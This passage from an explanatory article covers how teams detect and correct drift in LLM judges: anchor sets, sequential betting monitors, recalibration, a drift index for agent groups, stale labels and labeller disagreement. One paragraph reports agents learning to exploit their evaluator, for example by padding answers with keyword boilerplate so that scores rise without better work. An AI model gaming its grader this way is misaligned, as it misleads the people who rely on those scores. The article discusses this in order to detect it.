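The full procedure cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, or roughly $1.00 instead of $1.56 per thousand answers at Li's prices. A version that cost 21% as much as the strong judge missed most of the agent's declines. These figures leave out the cost of labelling 200 anchors, because both datasets came with human ratings.

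Li ran each judge once over each dataset, stored the scores and drew all the streams from them. The 60 out of 60 result therefore comes from 60 replays of a single change of model. Reusing stored scores also meant that an unchanged judge always gave an anchor exactly the same score, whereas a live judge often doesn't. A baseline measured in one live pass would be slightly wrong, and the betting process would eventually flag even a small constant error as a change in the judge. A team can reduce the error by grading every anchor several times before it sets the baseline.

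Comparing each anchor with its own original score could probably also shorten the delays. Li compares every gap with the average for the whole set, so ordinary differences between anchors add noise that a paired comparison would remove.

### An index that compares agents with their own past

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a way to detect drift without human labels. Its Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures of how far a group of agents has moved from its behaviour in its first 20 interactions. Consistency of responses counts for 30%, tool use and coordination between agents for 25% each, and a group of measures that includes answer length and human intervention for 20%. An index of 1 means perfect stability. The system raises an alarm if the index falls below 0.75 in three successive windows of 50 interactions.

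Rath reports that drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and that adding examples from the first interactions to the agents' prompts reduced drift by 70.4%. But all the figures come from 847 simulated workflows. The simulation modelled agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and it also generated the correctness labels. The figures therefore depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents drift and can't show how often real agents drift. Drifting systems also needed three times as many human interventions, but this result is partly circular because the intervention rate is one of the 12 measures that define drift.

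Even with real data, the index would help answer a different question from Li's, because it measures change and not quality. An agent that found a better way to use its tools would score as less stable. The interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied might well have triggered an alarm while it was improving. If a provider replaced a judge working among the agents, agreement between them would probably fall, but the index couldn't show which agent had changed. It could still be an easy way to flag changes for investigation, if someone first tests it on real systems.

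### Correcting the judge after an alarm

After a team finds that its judge has changed, it can use human labels to put the new scores back on the old scale. Without this step, the 133-point shift that Sunkavalli measured between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 would look like a decline in essay quality. Calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays cut the average false change to 0.1 points, although the error in any one deployment could be as large as about 13 points in either direction.

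The number of human-rated answers limits which correction a team can trust. Mukherjee and colleagues found that with fewer than about 40, they couldn't tell whether rescaling a judge's scores helped. Their judge did better when they put the human-rated answers in its prompt as examples. A team that does this needs different answers for its anchor set, because a judge can copy labels it has been shown. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a straight-line correction with a neural network that can reshape the whole distribution of scores. The straight line was at least as good with 100 anchors, but the network was better on every measure with 1,500.

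### Anchors that no longer fit the work

Fixed answers can become wrong when the world changes. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes this in AppWorld, a test of agents that carry out tasks in simulated apps. When the researchers changed details of the simulated world, such as phone numbers, the original scoring software compared agents with the old answers and failed those that had adapted correctly. Updating the answers also required care, because in 40 of 678 tasks a background change to the contacts interacted with a swapped phone number and altered the target again.

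An outdated label can make a judge appear to get worse when it has improved. Suppose an anchor set includes a pitch like the one for the Chinese tutoring company, which people rated highly before the 2021 ban. If a new judge marks the pitch down because of the ban, the anchor monitor will treat the lower score as evidence of drift. Li acknowledges that the verdict "judge" means less when the standard behind the labels has changed, and recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. Criteria drift can also make labels outdated, even when nothing in the world has changed. After a deliberate revision of the rubric, every anchor needs a new label.

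The agent's work can also become less like the anchors. If the anchors are short answers and the agent now writes long reports, a judge could change how it grades reports without changing its anchor scores. The agent may also have learned to exploit the judge. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring how agents adapt to their evaluators, warns that even a well-calibrated judge can pull an agent towards the judge's preferences through repeated feedback. Old anchors contain nothing like the keyword boilerplate of Wahi's agent, so the judge would grade them as before while the agent's scores rose without its work improving. Only new human grades of recent answers can reveal this.

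Replacing all the anchors at once can also hide drift, because the team has to calculate a new baseline from the current judge, which may already have drifted a little. It is safer to replace a few anchors at a time and keep some of the originals permanently.

### Human labels that disagree

Drift can still be detected when the labels are inconsistent. If a strict person labelled every anchor, the gaps and the baseline are too high by the same amount, so the error cancels out when they are compared. Random labelling errors stay fixed once the team freezes the labels. They make the gaps vary more between anchors, which delays an alarm but doesn't cause false ones.

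If a new, stricter person labels the replacements, the human labels fall, the gaps rise and the judge seems to have become more lenient. This effect could be large, and a single correction for strictness wouldn't remove it. The stricter of Zhang and Esposito's reviewers scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than the other on the agent's response delays but only 0.13 lower on the structure of the conversation, and reported fewer critical failures. A team should have both labellers grade some of the same anchors and compare their scores on each criterion.

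Correcting drift is more sensitive to the labels than detecting it is. A judge calibrated on a strict person's labels becomes strict too, and the anchor scores will not show it. Several people should therefore label each anchor, at least where the scores decide whether work passes.

### Changes that leave the average alone

Li's anchor monitor follows the average gap, so it can miss a judge that has changed which answers it prefers. If a new judge is 0.1 harsher on weak anchors and 0.1 more lenient on an equal number of strong ones, the average doesn't change. The monitor would also miss a judge that gave every anchor the old average score. In a mild case from Li's data, the average score for correctness on HelpSteer2 fell by only 0.008 when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 3.1 Pro, although 30% of the answers received a different score.

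A team could run separate betting processes for weak and strong anchors. In the worked example, four gamblers would then share the 5% error rate, and the threshold would double to 80. Reaching it would take 46 anchors from one group, or about 92 in total if the groups were the same size, compared with 39 before. The team would then detect harshness towards weak work that leniency towards strong work had cancelled out, but would still miss a change in how the grader ranked anchors within either group.

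Even when the monitor detects a change in ranking, rescaling can't undo it, as Zhang and Yang found with Gemma. A team can use their 200-call audit to check for such changes before a new judge takes over, while it can still keep the old one. If the judge changes without notice, the old one may no longer be available, and the team then has to regrade any earlier work it wants to compare with new work.
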